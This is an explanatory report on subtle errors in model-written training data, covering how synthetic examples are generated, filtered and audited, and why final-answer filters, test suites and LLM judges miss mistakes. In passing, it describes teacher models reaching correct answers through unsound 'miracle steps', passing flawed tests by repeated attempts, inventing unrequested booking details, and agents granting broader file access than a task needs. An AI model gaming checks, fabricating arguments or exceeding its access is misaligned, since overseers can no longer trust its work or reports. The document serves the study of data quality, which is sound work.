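# How subtly wrong model-generated training data shapes model behaviour

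## How model-written training data is made and what a subtle error is

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for each token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. In pretraining, a developer runs the model over trillions of tokens of general text and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine these probabilities, so that it predicts the text better. Fine-tuning then adjusts the parameters further, using a much smaller set of examples that each pair a request with the response the developer wants. People used to write nearly all of this material. Language models now write a large part of it, and some of what they write contains small mistakes of fact, logic or tool use that no check catches.

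A training example consists of a request and the desired response. It is a *synthetic example* if a language model wrote all or part of it. The model that writes or grades the text is the *teacher*, and the model trained on it is the *student*. *Distillation* means training a student to imitate a teacher's outputs or token probabilities. The teacher is often another company's model.

### From the teacher's draft to the student

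Making the data starts with requests, which a teacher can also write. For a set of financial tasks in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a teacher wrote questions that an analyst might ask about passages from large American companies' regulatory filings. The developers used repeated attempts and voting to check that each question had an answer. Teachers then solved the questions that passed, using the same search and document tools that the student would later have.

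A solution of this kind is a *trajectory*, the full record of an agent's task. An agent is a model that works in several steps and uses tools. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026), a report on a research agent, treats a trajectory as a series of triplets, each made up of a thought, an action, and the observation that comes back. The thoughts form the *reasoning trace*, the written steps a model produces before its final answer. The action is usually a *tool call*, a structured request to run an outside function, with a function name and argument values. The developer describes each function to the model in advance. In a sample from NVIDIA's model card for Nemotron 3 Ultra (2026), the function get_weather requires a city and accepts an optional temperature unit.

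Researchers then filter the generated data. In *Fisher-R1* (2026), which trains agents to carry out statistical tests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 4,611 trajectories in five fixed steps: a first look at the data, a closer look at distributions and missing values, a check of the candidate test's assumptions, the analysis itself, and a conclusion. The researchers kept a trajectory only if its format was valid, a program could read its conclusion, and that conclusion (reject the hypothesis or don't) matched the answer key. If the trajectory reported a p-value, a measure of how surprising the data would be if the hypothesis were true, it had to be on the same side of 0.05 as the key's p-value and within a factor of ten of it. This left 3,851 trajectories, or 83.5%.

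Those conditions can miss errors. If the key gives 0.03, a trajectory that reports 0.004 passes. A trajectory that checks the wrong assumption in the third step but reaches the right verdict also passes, because none of the conditions covers that step.

Filtering can shrink a dataset without making it more accurate. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA took a public set of more than 97,000 search trajectories, all generated by OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and cut it to about 21,700 by removing examples whose sources were not cleared for commercial use. In *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), the standard filters removed prompts that overlapped with the test questions and responses that revealed the teacher model's identity or contained Chinese characters. Keeping only the trajectories that passed a test of the work itself was an additional experiment, possible only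 where such tests existed.

Sometimes the same model writes the training data and grades it. When NVIDIA translated English web documents into twelve Indian languages for Nemotron 3.5 Super, Gemma-4-31B-it wrote each translation and scored it against the original from 0 to 100. NVIDIA kept translations that scored 75 or more, and the model rewrote and rechecked the rest. People reviewed only samples, and NVIDIA notes that a model grading its own translations may favour them.

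### The fine-tuning loss

The student trains on whatever the filters leave. The usual method is *supervised fine-tuning*: further training of an existing model to reproduce given responses token by token. Training lowers a quantity called the loss. If x is the request and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the recorded response, the loss for one example, in the form that *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026) gives for distillation from teacher-written text, is

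L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the student assigns to the recorded token, given the request and the preceding part of the response. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, while one with a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. The loss falls only as the recorded tokens become more probable.

The sum includes only tokens in the assistant's response, not those in the request, a form of masking that Motif Technologies describes in *Motif 3* (2026). *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* gives a version of the formula for trajectories, in which thoughts and tool calls count but tool outputs serve only as context. The student therefore learns to produce tool calls but not the outputs they return.

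The formula has no term for truth, so the digits of a wrong year enter the sum exactly as the right digits would. The size of the correction doesn't depend on truth either. A training step raises the student's raw score for the recorded token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the student gave that token, and lowers the score of every other token in proportion to that token's own probability. A wrong token with a low probability therefore gets a larger increase than a right token with a high one. Good examples have to be separated from bad ones earlier, when the teacher writes or the filters run.

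Distillation through token probabilities works differently but shares this property. In the on-policy variant described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, the student writes a response and the teacher computes a probability for every token in it. Each token's weight is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's. Training then raises the probability of tokens that the teacher rates higher than the student does, and lowers the probability of those it rates lower. There is no separate verifier, so a teacher's mistaken preference affects the student as much as a sound one.

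### Obvious errors and subtle ones

Many errors in teacher output are obvious, in the sense that they can be found from the form of the text. The MiroMind team, which built MiroThinker, found that raw trajectories from strong models often contained repetition, wrong tool names, or arguments that a program couldn't parse. Fixed rules can remove such errors. NVIDIA discards examples that contain tool calls but no tool definitions, as well as traces that repeat the same run of words, and it puts code through a compiler.

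A *subtle error* is an error in a fluent, well-formed training example that a reader or program can miss unless they check the content against something outside the example. The rest of the discussion uses three invented examples.

The first is a factual error. A user asks when the Suez Canal opened, and the teacher answers "in November 1867". The month is right, but the year should be 1869. The answer reads normally, so only someone who knows the date or looks it up will notice the mistake.

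The next example contains a logical error. A car drives for one hour at 40 km/h and for one hour at 60 km/h, and the user asks for its average speed. The teacher's trace reads, "The average speed of a journey is the average of its speeds, so the answer is 50 km/h." The answer is correct, but the rule is false and works here only because the two stretches took equal time. If they had covered equal distances instead, the average would have been 48 km/h. A filter that compares final answers passes this example, and a student that learns the rule will get problems wrong when the stretches take different amounts of time.

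The last error is in tool use. A user writes, "Book a table for four at Lucia's." The booking function requires a restaurant, a party size and a date. The teacher calls it with Lucia's, 4 and 13 June. The function exists and every argument has the right type, but the user never gave a date.

In this last case, a structural filter can even favour the error. It would remove a call without a date, because the function's definition requires one, but keep a call with an invented date. A response that asks "For which day?" may also be discarded. NVIDIA assembled 14,169 trajectories for one visual tool-use dataset by requiring, among other things, that the answer match a reference and that the required tools run successfully. A similar rule for restaurant bookings would discard the question, because no tool ran.

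### Behavioural boundaries

In the booking example, the model should call the function if the request includes a date. If the date is missing, the model can guess one, ask for it, or decline. A *behavioural boundary* is the line between requests where a model does one thing and requests where it does another. Here, it separates the booking requests where the model calls the function from those where it does something else. Some requests fall close to this boundary. "Book a table for tonight" contains a date if the model has access to a calendar. "Book a table for our anniversary" contains one only if the model has a record of the anniversary.

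The student model has to learn from examples when to call a function, because it is given no explicit rule. Examples far from the boundary between calling and not calling help little. A thousand requests that include both a restaurant and a date, each paired with a correct call, fit the policy "call the function when the user gives a date" as well as they fit "call the function when the user names a restaurant". To distinguish the two policies, the student needs requests that include one detail but not the other, such as a restaurant without a date.

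This makes a dataset's overall error rate a poor guide to what a student will learn. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 booking examples, 200 requests lack a date, and the teacher guesses one in 100 of those. The set is 99% correct overall, but half of its examples of how to handle a missing date are wrong.

Training data can greatly shift the line a model draws between answering and admitting ignorance. *It's All Training* (2026) introduces SYNTH, a pretraining corpus of entirely synthetic text generated from about 50,000 Wikipedia articles. When asked about entities outside those articles, a model trained on SYNTH abstained for 67% of them, compared with 7% for a comparable model trained on web text. Because the entire corpus differed between the two models, the comparison can't identify which examples caused the difference.

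Some developers target training examples at a model's weak points. Motif Technologies first trained a preliminary student, searched its failed trajectories for the decisions it tended to get wrong, and then generated related cases with corrected actions. This seems a sensible use of effort, but an error in one of the corrections would fall where the student has few other examples to learn from.

### How common model-written data is

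Most fine-tuning data is synthetic. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* describes the data for its supervised fine-tuning stage this way and names the teacher models, all from other companies: Kimi K3 for mathematics and science, DeepSeek V4 Pro for proofs, and GLM-5.2 for competitive programming.

Pretraining data is more mixed, but it can include a large amount of model-written text. The data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the models in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the largest of which trained on 17 trillion tokens. About 6.5 trillion of the synthetic tokens were rephrasings of web documents, for instance as questions and answers. The facts in such text come from the source document, and the teacher model can introduce errors when it rewords the document.

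Developers also train on datasets that other companies release. About 70% of Motif 3's pretraining corpus comes from NVIDIA's public releases, as does the core of its fine-tuning data. The pretraining releases mix crawled and synthetic text, so not all of that 70% is synthetic. But an error from a teacher model that NVIDIA used can end up in a model from a company that never used that teacher.

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes an exception, a model whose developers chose not to include language-model output in its 30 trillion tokens of pretraining data and tried to remove AI-written text from the sources they collected. They also didn't distill from other companies' models, because they believed that abilities learned by imitation lack steerability and robustness. Later training stages do include self-distillation, so the model still learns partly from model-written text.

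### What each kind of study can answer

Audits estimate how many errors such data contains by having people or stronger models recheck a sample from a finished dataset. They can't show whether the errors they find do any harm, because they don't involve training a student model. To study how errors get past the checks, researchers give a filter or a reviewer examples with known errors and count how many pass. Theoretical work uses the loss to derive what a student would learn from wrong examples, including errors that recur, under assumptions that real training meets only roughly.

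Finding out what errors do to a model requires training one. In the cleanest experiments, researchers train copies of the same student model on datasets that differ only in their errors. Adding errors to a dataset lets researchers control their number and kind, but the errors are artificial. Researchers can instead remove mistakes the teacher model actually made and retrain the student, but this also changes the size and mix of the data, and either change could account for part of the result.

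An experiment can miss the effect of an error if it measures the wrong thing. If a student model learned the false rule about average speed but was tested only on journeys with equal times, the rule would still give the right final answers. Some experiments therefore check the reasoning step by step. Experiments with false facts test whether the student only repeats them or also becomes more likely to make things up. Experiments with subtly bad advice test whether the student's behaviour changes on unrelated requests.

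When a distillation study records the teacher's errors, researchers can check which of them the student picks up. The teacher's overall score is not enough to show this. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) trained students on identical questions with answers from different teachers. Kimi K3, the strongest teacher, scored 27.0 on the benchmark CL-bench, but its student was the weakest, at 19.7. The best student, at 22.8, was trained on answers from Qwen3.8-2.4T, which itself scored only 23.9. Something in the answers other than the teacher's ability made the difference, but it is impossible to tell whether errors contributed without knowing which answers were wrong.

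## How many errors audits find in synthetic training data

In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) audited an early set of model-written instructions. Starting from 175 human-written tasks, they used GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, to generate more than 52,000 new instructions with inputs and outputs. Their filters removed near-duplicates and malformed text but did not check whether the outputs were correct. One author then judged 200 randomly chosen examples. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of them, the input suited the instruction in 79%, and the output was correct and acceptable in 58%. Only 54% passed all three checks.

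Training GPT-3 on this data nevertheless raised its score on a benchmark of unseen tasks from 6.8 to 39.9. Before training, it had mostly answered such instructions with irrelevant or repetitive text. Wang and colleagues note that most of the faulty examples still had the right format or were partly correct, so even a wrong answer could show the model what kind of response an instruction calls for. Current models already produce the right kind of response, so we can infer little from this result about how the same error rate would affect them.

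### Several error rates for one medical corpus

In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) checked their data in several ways, and the results depended heavily on the method. Their corpus contains about 534,000 medical questions and answers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrote all the answers and most of the questions; the other questions come from public collections.

One clinician checked 60 model-written items from an earlier version of the corpus and rejected 10, or 16.7%. The sample was small, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 9% to 28%. Six items contained a factual error, four an unsafe recommendation, four invented information, and ten an ambiguous question. An item could have more than one of these faults. The developers then regenerated answers that had been cut off and dropped questions whose recorded answer the teacher model never reproduced, so the 16.7%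 rejection rate doesn't describe the corpus they released.

Two LLM judges (language models that grade other models' outputs), Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemma-4-31B, checked the released version. Each flagged an item if it scored badly on any of five clinical criteria. Gemini flagged nine of the ten items the clinician had rejected, and Gemma flagged eight. But Gemini also flagged 17 of the 50 items the clinician had accepted, and Gemma flagged 11. Both judges were worse at identifying what was wrong with an item, and each found only three of the six factual errors and one of the four cases of invented information.

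Gemini flagged 12.2% of the final corpus and Gemma 9.7%, estimated from 200 random rows in each of its four parts and weighted by the size of the parts. Gemini had flagged 26 of the 60 earlier items, so the repairs probably helped, although the two samples mix the parts in different proportions. The judges disagreed much more on the model-written patient cases, where Gemini marked 26% as containing a factual error and Gemma 8%. The judges missed some real errors and flagged some acceptable items, so the true rate could be higher or lower than their figures.

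The developers also checked the multiple-choice questions by having gpt-oss-120b answer each one eight times, and dropped a question if the model never chose the recorded answer. This happened for 8.4% of the questions with human answers, and for 7.7% and 8.2% in the two sets with model-written answers. The check could understate errors in the model-written answers, because gpt-oss-120b had written them itself, and a model that misunderstands a point when it writes a question will probably misunderstand it again when it answers. Qwen3.8-27B, a model from another developer, took the same test and missed 5.6% of the human answers but 7.2% and 6.2% of the model-written ones.

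Neither set of figures measures how often the answer keys are wrong, because a model can also miss a correct answer when the question is too hard for it, and the developers counted attempts that were cut off as misses. In most misses, though, every recorded attempt chose the same letter, which differed from the key, so either the key is wrong or the model is consistently mistaken.

### Code and mathematics

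Synthetic code data can contain many errors, even though programs can test code. *X-Coder* (2026) describes synthetic competitive programming tasks, each with a reference solution and a set of tests. The developers manually checked 150 tasks from their fine-tuning data. They judged that 10% of the tasks were poorly defined, 12.7% had wrong reference solutions, and 12.7% had wrong expected test outputs. The last two groups may overlap.

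Almost all of the wrong test outputs (94%) had the same cause. Some tasks specified a function but no format for its input and output, and the tests generated for them expected an empty output. This is a *systematic error*, which recurs on the same kind of input, unlike a *random error*, which follows no pattern. Systematic errors can be easy to remove once noticed. The developers removed these with a fixed rule before building the final training set, but the rule does not address the wrong reference solutions.

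Tests can also accept bad code. SWE-Gym is a collection of software tasks in which an agent has to write a patch, a change to existing code that resolves a reported issue. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) had models from two families review 1,854 different patches that passed the tests in a version of the collection labelled Clean. The models judged 26.1% to be *false positives*, examples that pass a check although they contain an error. Another 37.3% remained undetermined because the two families hadn't both labelled them correct. If the verdicts are right, the share of faulty patches could be between 26% and 63%. The false positives were spread across many tasks, as 224 of the 432 tasks with a passing patch had at least one.

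The same study also found that the tests in 1,091 of 2,001 audited tasks could reject a correct patch. In about half of these tasks, the tests checked for behaviour that the issue did not specify.

The evidence on mathematics is thinner. For *ResearchMath-14K* (2026), a collection of research-level problems assembled with agents, four doctoral students reviewed problem statements they felt familiar enough to judge. In five reviews (3.6%), they reported a specific defect that could mislead or block a reader. They assessed whether the statements were clear and complete, not whether anyone's solution was right. *MathMixup* (2026) reports manual checks of only about 10% of its synthetic problems because of the cost, and acknowledges that the rest may contain errors. *MathDebugger* (2025) offers thousands of synthetic questions and answers that people have checked, but it deliberately balances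 2,000 correct questions with 2,000 erroneous ones to test error detectors, so it doesn't show how often errors occur naturally.

### Audits after filtering

Audits find fewer errors when they sample data that has already been filtered. *QUEST* (2026), which trains research agents on synthetic tasks, shows this within a single project. Each of its objective tasks comes with a list of grading criteria and a program that applies them. Four graduate students checked 50 of these programs and found that two wouldn't run and six applied the criteria incorrectly. Some of the six only compared the text of an answer and didn't verify its content.

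The developers later audited the final fine-tuning data. Ten annotators examined 100 objective tasks, each of which could take more than an hour, and found three grading programs that departed from the requirements but no wrong final answers. The developers attribute the improvement to the filtering in between, which discarded many poor examples. They had cut the objective tasks from 17,000 to 5,934 in earlier rounds. The final audit gives a fair picture of the training data but doesn't show how often the generator fails.

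The sample for *SynthAVE* (2026), a set of model-made labels for online products, was even more selective. All 400 labels came from cases where the labelling system and a majority of the LLM judges agreed. An expert reviewed them, overturned 12 (3.0%) and marked six more as unsure. The 3.0% is therefore the error rate when the system and judges agree, and the rate among disputed labels is probably higher.

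### What developers remove and what they keep

Many developers publish no audit, only the number of examples before and after filtering. The difference between those numbers can't be read as an error rate, as *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) illustrates. The paper trains agents to delegate parts of a task to other agents and to give each of them access to the tools and files it needs. The model GLM-5.2 generated 4,413 trajectories. A judge found at least one fault in 1,542 of them, or 35%, and the developers kept the remaining 2,871.

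Some trajectories were rejected for more than one reason. The judge found 895 wrong or incomplete results, 431 cases in which the agent hadn't really followed the required procedure, and 129 file access violations. It also found 385 trajectories that read unnaturally, a fault of style that need not involve an error.

GLM-5.2 was both the teacher and the judge. To check its judgements, the developers had GPT-6 Sol judge 100 random unfiltered trajectories, and the two models agreed on 91. About 65 of the 100 would have passed the filter, so if all nine disagreements were among those, GPT-6 Sol would have rejected 14% of what GLM-5.2 kept. This check would also miss any errors that both models overlook.

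The judge's listed criteria also omit whether the access was broader than necessary, even though the dataset is meant to teach the boundary between access that a delegated task needs and access that it doesn't. The criteria cover whether the agents completed the task, used the procedure, behaved naturally and stayed within the access they had. A trajectory in which an agent hands over a whole folder when only one file is needed could meet all of them.

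Filters also remove good examples. Bashir, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data*, generated 31,777 questions and answers about German law, and a reviewing model cut these to 23,905. It discarded near-duplicate questions as well as answers that the text of the law didn't support, so the loss of a quarter overstates the errors by an unknown amount. The reviewer kept all 441 questions that required combining several sections of the law. They may all have been sound, or the reviewer may have been unable to find the errors in the hardest material. For code, *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) found that 49% of the samples that failed model-written tests passed tests written by junior programmers.

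Some developers keep flawed examples on purpose. In *VeriGraph*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to analyse data by writing and running code. They removed trajectories with malformed tool calls or no submitted answer, those in which more than half of the code failed to run, and those whose final answer a judge scored poorly. But to show the student model how to recover, they kept some trajectories in which the agent made a mistake and then corrected it or worked around it. They describe these as a small fraction but don't give a number.

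Jin and colleagues also cut the trajectories into shorter examples with only the next action as the target. They discarded an example if that action failed, but allowed mistakes in the steps before it. The student therefore trains only on the recovery, with the earlier mistake as context. Training on the full trajectory with the usual loss would also train the student to make the mistake.

*MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* describes a check for a fault more like the invented booking date. In training examples that consist of a plan and a first tool call, an LLM judge rejected plans that guessed too early which person or thing a question was about, or that made a search too narrow. The teacher then tried again, and the developers dropped the example if it kept failing. The paper doesn't report how often this happened, so readers can't tell how prone the teacher was to guessing.

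### Why the rates don't form a ranking

These figures do not show that product labels, at 3%, are cleaner than medical answers, at 10% or 17%. The product labels had already been filtered by a vote, while the clinician reviewed the medical corpus before its repair. The definitions of an error also differ. An ambiguous question counted as an error in the medical data, but a mathematics student could choose a more familiar problem. A clinician, a developer reading their own data and a language model will also notice different errors.

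The error rate an audit finds also depends on the length of the examples. Suppose a teacher makes a mistake in 1% of its steps, with each mistake independent of the others. An audit of single steps would find an error rate of 1%. For the same teacher, an audit that counted every 50-step trajectory containing a mistake would find 39%, and one that checked only final answers might find almost no errors if the teacher usually recovered.

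Errors near a behavioural boundary are also hard to find because a random sample contains few examples from there. A random sample of 200 from the hypothetical 10,000 booking examples would contain about four requests without a date, two of them answered with a guessed date. The auditor would report an error rate of 1% and have little reason to suspect that half of the examples without a requested date are wrong. To find out, the auditor would have to check those examples separately.

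### Tracing a model's mistakes to its data

Hosen (2025), in *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs*, tried to trace a model's mistakes back to errors in its training data. He had fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to advise people who want to study abroad, using 2,676 conversations all written by Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. All of them passed the format check, but no stage of the process checked the facts.

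On 50 requests held back from training, an LLM judge preferred the original model's answer 23 times and the fine-tuned model's 9 times. Among the requests where the judge scored the two models' accuracy differently, Hosen checked the answers to the most sensitive ones against official sources. In four cases, the fine-tuned model stated something false and the original model did not. For example, it told a user that international students in Australia become eligible for Medicare, the public health insurance, after six months. They generally don't, and their visa requires them to buy separate cover.

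The training data contained a similar claim that gave the period as twelve months. Hosen also found counterparts for the other three mistakes, though he matched them by type, not word for word. The fine-tuned model explained how to apply for a "Bachelor of Medicine at Stanford", which doesn't exist. The training data had entry requirements for an "MS in Data Science at Harvard Medical School", which doesn't exist either, because a template had combined degrees and universities regardless of what each university offers. In a random sample of 40 training answers, an LLM judge found at least one clearly false claim in 11 answers, or in 16 when less certain errors were counted.

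This makes the data a plausible source of the mistakes, but it doesn't show that the particular false answers caused them. The model may instead have learned to state specifics confidently in general, and the changed number of months in the Medicare answer fits either explanation. Hosen suggests comparing the two models on requests whose closest training examples are correct, which could help separate the explanations, but he hasn't run this test. If the fine-tuned model does worse on those requests too, false answers on the same topic can't be the whole cause.

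## Why automatic checks and human reviewers miss small errors

The false answers in Hosen's dataset all passed a check that examined their format, not whether they were true. Any check finds an error only if the error changes something the check examines. Screening for harmful content has the same limit. Anthropic showed in October 2026 that data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

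A check's miss rate, the share of faulty examples that pass, is easily confused with the share of passing examples that are faulty. The second number also depends on how many examples were faulty to begin with, so a poor check can look good on data with few errors.

### Final-answer filters

A final-answer filter extracts the answer from the end of a solution, converts it to a standard form so that 1/2 matches 0.5, and compares it with a reference. It doesn't check the steps, so it misses every error that doesn't change the answer, including the false rule about average speed. Researchers can measure how common these errors are among the solutions that pass.

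In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied solutions by Qwen3-4B, a small open model they had trained by rewarding only correct final answers. They collected 680 solutions, four for each of 170 competition problems. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to draft a list of ways bad reasoning had led to a correct answer. Four doctoral students with training in advanced mathematics then checked the solutions and sorted the faults into six types.

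| Type of fault | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | 34 | Divides by x without checking that x isn't zero; the solution happens to be x = 2 |
| Numerical coincidence | 22 | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4 |
| Overgeneralisation | 21 | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then asserts the rule for every n |
| Miracle step | 21 | Goes through confused steps, then writes the correct x = 1003 with no derivation |
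| Unverified assumption | 18 | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which turns out to be the case the question needs |
| Irrelevant error | 15 | Finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value |

The miracle steps suggest that the model had the answer before it had an argument for it. To test this, the researchers made the model answer without any working and looked at its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems whose solutions had miracle steps, compared with 63% of those whose solutions had other faults. Memorised answers would explain the difference, though the evidence is only a correlation.

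The annotators judged 304 (35%) of 859 solutions that reached the right answer to be unsound. This model and a version rewarded for sound reasoning wrote the solutions. The unsound share was 14% on MATH500, the easiest of the four problem sets for these models, and 53% on OlympiadBench. The annotators were strict enough to fault a solution that derives its result correctly and makes a mistake only in an optional check at the end, so 35% overstates how many solutions rest on a bad argument.

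Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, used a more lenient standard. Their annotators read solutions by Llama and Qwen models step by step, ignored slips that didn't affect the answer, and looked for jumps in reasoning, logical errors, calculation errors and misread concepts. They still found false positives for every model and problem set. In one solution, Llama-3.1-70B lists seven steps such as "derive a formula" and "simplify the formula", carries out none of them, and gives the correct answer, 245. General models made more such jumps than models specialised in mathematics. On hard problems, a specialised model with 1.5 billion parameters had a lower false-positive rate than Llama-3.1-70B.

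Both studies found more false positives on harder problems, which simple arithmetic can explain. Suppose a model reaches the right answer by luck in 5% of its attempts. On an easy problem that it solves soundly 70% of the time, lucky solutions make up one in fifteen of those that pass. On a hard problem that it solves soundly 5% of the time, they make up half. A developer who samples many attempts at a hard problem and keeps those with the right answer therefore also keeps lucky ones. Wang and colleagues point out that fine-tuning data for mathematics is often chosen by final answer alone. Finding out whether these solutions harm the student requires experiments that check the student's own steps.

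Newer models do much better. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Of 154 solutions with the right answer, 24 (16%) contained an error. Eight of those errors were in side explorations or were repaired later, seven concerned extra claims, and seven were calculation slips that didn't affect the result. Only the other two solutions reached the right answer without a valid argument. One of them answered a question about whether a violin's resonance frequency goes up or down when the player fits a mute. The model correctly answered "down", but its reason was that the amplitude falls, when the actual cause is the added mass.

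A final-answer filter also depends on its answer key. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 of the exam's questions and judged 16 of the reference answers wrong or physically defective. When the reference answer is wrong, the filter rejects correct solutions and keeps those that make the same mistake.

### Format and execution checks

A format check tests whether the text parses, any called function exists, and each argument has the right type. Subtle errors are well formed, so this check catches none of them, including the invented booking date.

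Execution checks run the code or the tool call. A check that only requires a program to run without crashing will accept any wrong result, and a test suite will miss an error that no test exercises. The SWE-Gym audit suggests that many faulty patches pass the tests, but it didn't count the faulty patches that failed them, so it can't show what share of faulty patches the tests miss.

Repeated attempts make flawed tests less reliable. Wang and colleagues cite Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), who found that when tests for code are flawed, a model's true accuracy can fall as it gets more attempts, because a growing share of the accepted programs are false positives. If the tests have a gap, a teacher model that keeps trying until they pass will eventually find it, and the problems that take it many tries are the ones it can't solve properly.

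### LLM judges

An LLM judge reads the steps in an example, along with the developer's instructions and sometimes a reference answer, and returns a verdict or a score. It could in principle catch any error, so its miss rate has to be measured, and judges' measured performance ranges from excellent to useless.

The judge used by Mang and colleagues is among the best. Gemini 2.5 Pro was given the problem, the reference answer and a description of the six faults. It missed only 9 of the 304 unsound solutions (3%), but wrongly flagged 93 of the 555 sound ones (17%). These results may overstate the judge's accuracy a little, because the human annotators sorted faults with a list that Gemini had drafted.

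The physics solutions were harder to judge. Yeadon and colleagues gave all 237, including 83 with wrong answers, to eight judges without showing them the reference answer. Claude Fable 5 caught 73% of the faulty solutions and flagged 4% of the good ones. Qwen3-32B caught 68% of the faulty solutions but also flagged 62% of the good ones, so its verdicts barely distinguished the two.

Giving the judges the correct answer helped mainly on solutions whose final answer was wrong. On those, their average catch rate rose by 30 percentage points, and even the weak judges caught at least 85%. On the 24 solutions that had a right answer but contained an error, the average went from about 52% to 44%, a change small enough to be chance. The judges were largely doing what a final-answer filter does. If a developer has already run such a filter, a judge with the answer key adds less than its overall accuracy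 suggests, because the remaining errors are in solutions with right answers, where the key doesn't help.

A wrong answer key makes judges miss more errors than they would with no key. When judges were told that the wrong answers in 82 solutions were correct, they flagged the solutions at a rate 39 percentage points lower than with no key. Stronger judges were also affected, with Fable 5's rate falling from 83% to 19%. In 98 of the 177 cases where a judge without a key had located the first false step exactly, the same judge passed the solution when given the wrong key.

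### Evidence outside the text

Even a careful judge can't detect some errors from the text it is given. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example. A user asked how much it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain enough information to say. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong in three runs. When it also saw the passages, it flagged the reply, because one of them gave a price range per square foot.

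The researchers repeated this comparison on public datasets, using the same judge and instructions with and without the source document. They used 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported, and measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsupported claims caught and the share of supported claims accepted. Guessing gives 0.5. Three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Without the document, the most expensive judge, Claude Opus 4.8, scored lower than the cheaper judges did with it, even though it cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest.

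How much seeing the source helps a judge catch errors is less certain. In 400 answers with 562 marked errors, one judge's catch rate rose from 65% to 91% when it saw the source. Those rates depend on a small model's decisions about whether a complaint refers to the marked error. Under a stricter rule, which compares quoted words, the rates were 95% without the source and 92% with it. Without the source, the judge had complained about so much that its quotations covered nearly all the text. On error-free answers, judges without the source flagged 73% to 80% of the text.

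Checking the same text again doesn't help. When Kumar and colleagues added a detector for contradictions within the answer, the judge's catch rate fell from 65% to 30%, because the answers contradicted their sources, not themselves. A correct reference answer can't always replace the source either. A judge of summaries scored 0.769 when it could compare them with the news article. When it also saw a correct summary written by a person, its score fell to 0.618, because it began to flag true sentences that the human summary had left out. A reference answer did help on questions with a single right answer.

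The judge doesn't need a long source. When it was given only the three sentences nearest to each claim, on average 11% of the source, it kept 98% of its catch rate. In the booking example it needs even less, just the user's one-line request. Without that request, the call alone, with "Lucia's", "4" and "13 June", doesn't show that the date is invented. The Suez Canal example has no source in the conversation, so the judge has to rely on what it learned in its own training.

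### Errors planted in long documents

A judge may fail to connect two passages even when it has all the evidence. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 973 mostly Chinese financial documents containing 4,123 planted errors of 15 types. GPT-4o wrote the errors and confirmed that they were real, and financial experts then reviewed them. A judge scored a hit only if it quoted the faulty sentence and named the type of error.

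GPT-4o, the best model in the main test, found 79% of general errors (such as impossible dates), 52% of errors that take financial knowledge to spot (such as a misused term), and 57% of errors that take reasoning across the document. The differences within these groups are larger. It found 91% of the impossible dates but only 22% of the calculation errors, such as a total that doesn't match its parts. More than half of its flags were wrong. These detection rates probably overstate its ability, since an error stayed in the set only if GPT-4o had recognised it once before.

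Most of the models were old by the time the paper appeared, as the researchers had tested the GPT models in May 2025. GPT-5 found 50% of the 198 errors in a small English set. The best scores fell with document length, from about 60% on short industry reports to below 10% on bond prospectuses. These scores combine the share of errors found with the share of flags that were right. Models also tended to find fewer errors in the middle of a document than at its end. Trajectories in agent training data can be long too, and an invented argument in the twentieth of fifty steps would be similarly easy to miss.

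Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, edited 16 agent transcripts so that each broke a grading rule but otherwise still made sense, then tested whether model judges noticed. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each caught 14, and Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11. The sample is too small for the difference between models to mean much, but missing two to five of 16 deliberate errors is a substantial rate. On other tasks, adding blank lines or extra spaces changed some verdicts, so a judge can also reject a good example because of its formatting.

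### Mistakes that models share

A judge model with no source to consult checks an example against what it learned in training. If the teacher model writes that the Suez Canal opened in 1867 instead of 1869, and the judge learned the same wrong date, the judge passes the answer. The more often the two models share errors like this, the more errors the judge misses.

Language models very often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they had chosen the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. On a second set, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more of their mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when different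 companies had built them. When the researchers used one model's answers to grade the others, models weaker than the grader scored too high because the mistakes they shared with it counted as correct.

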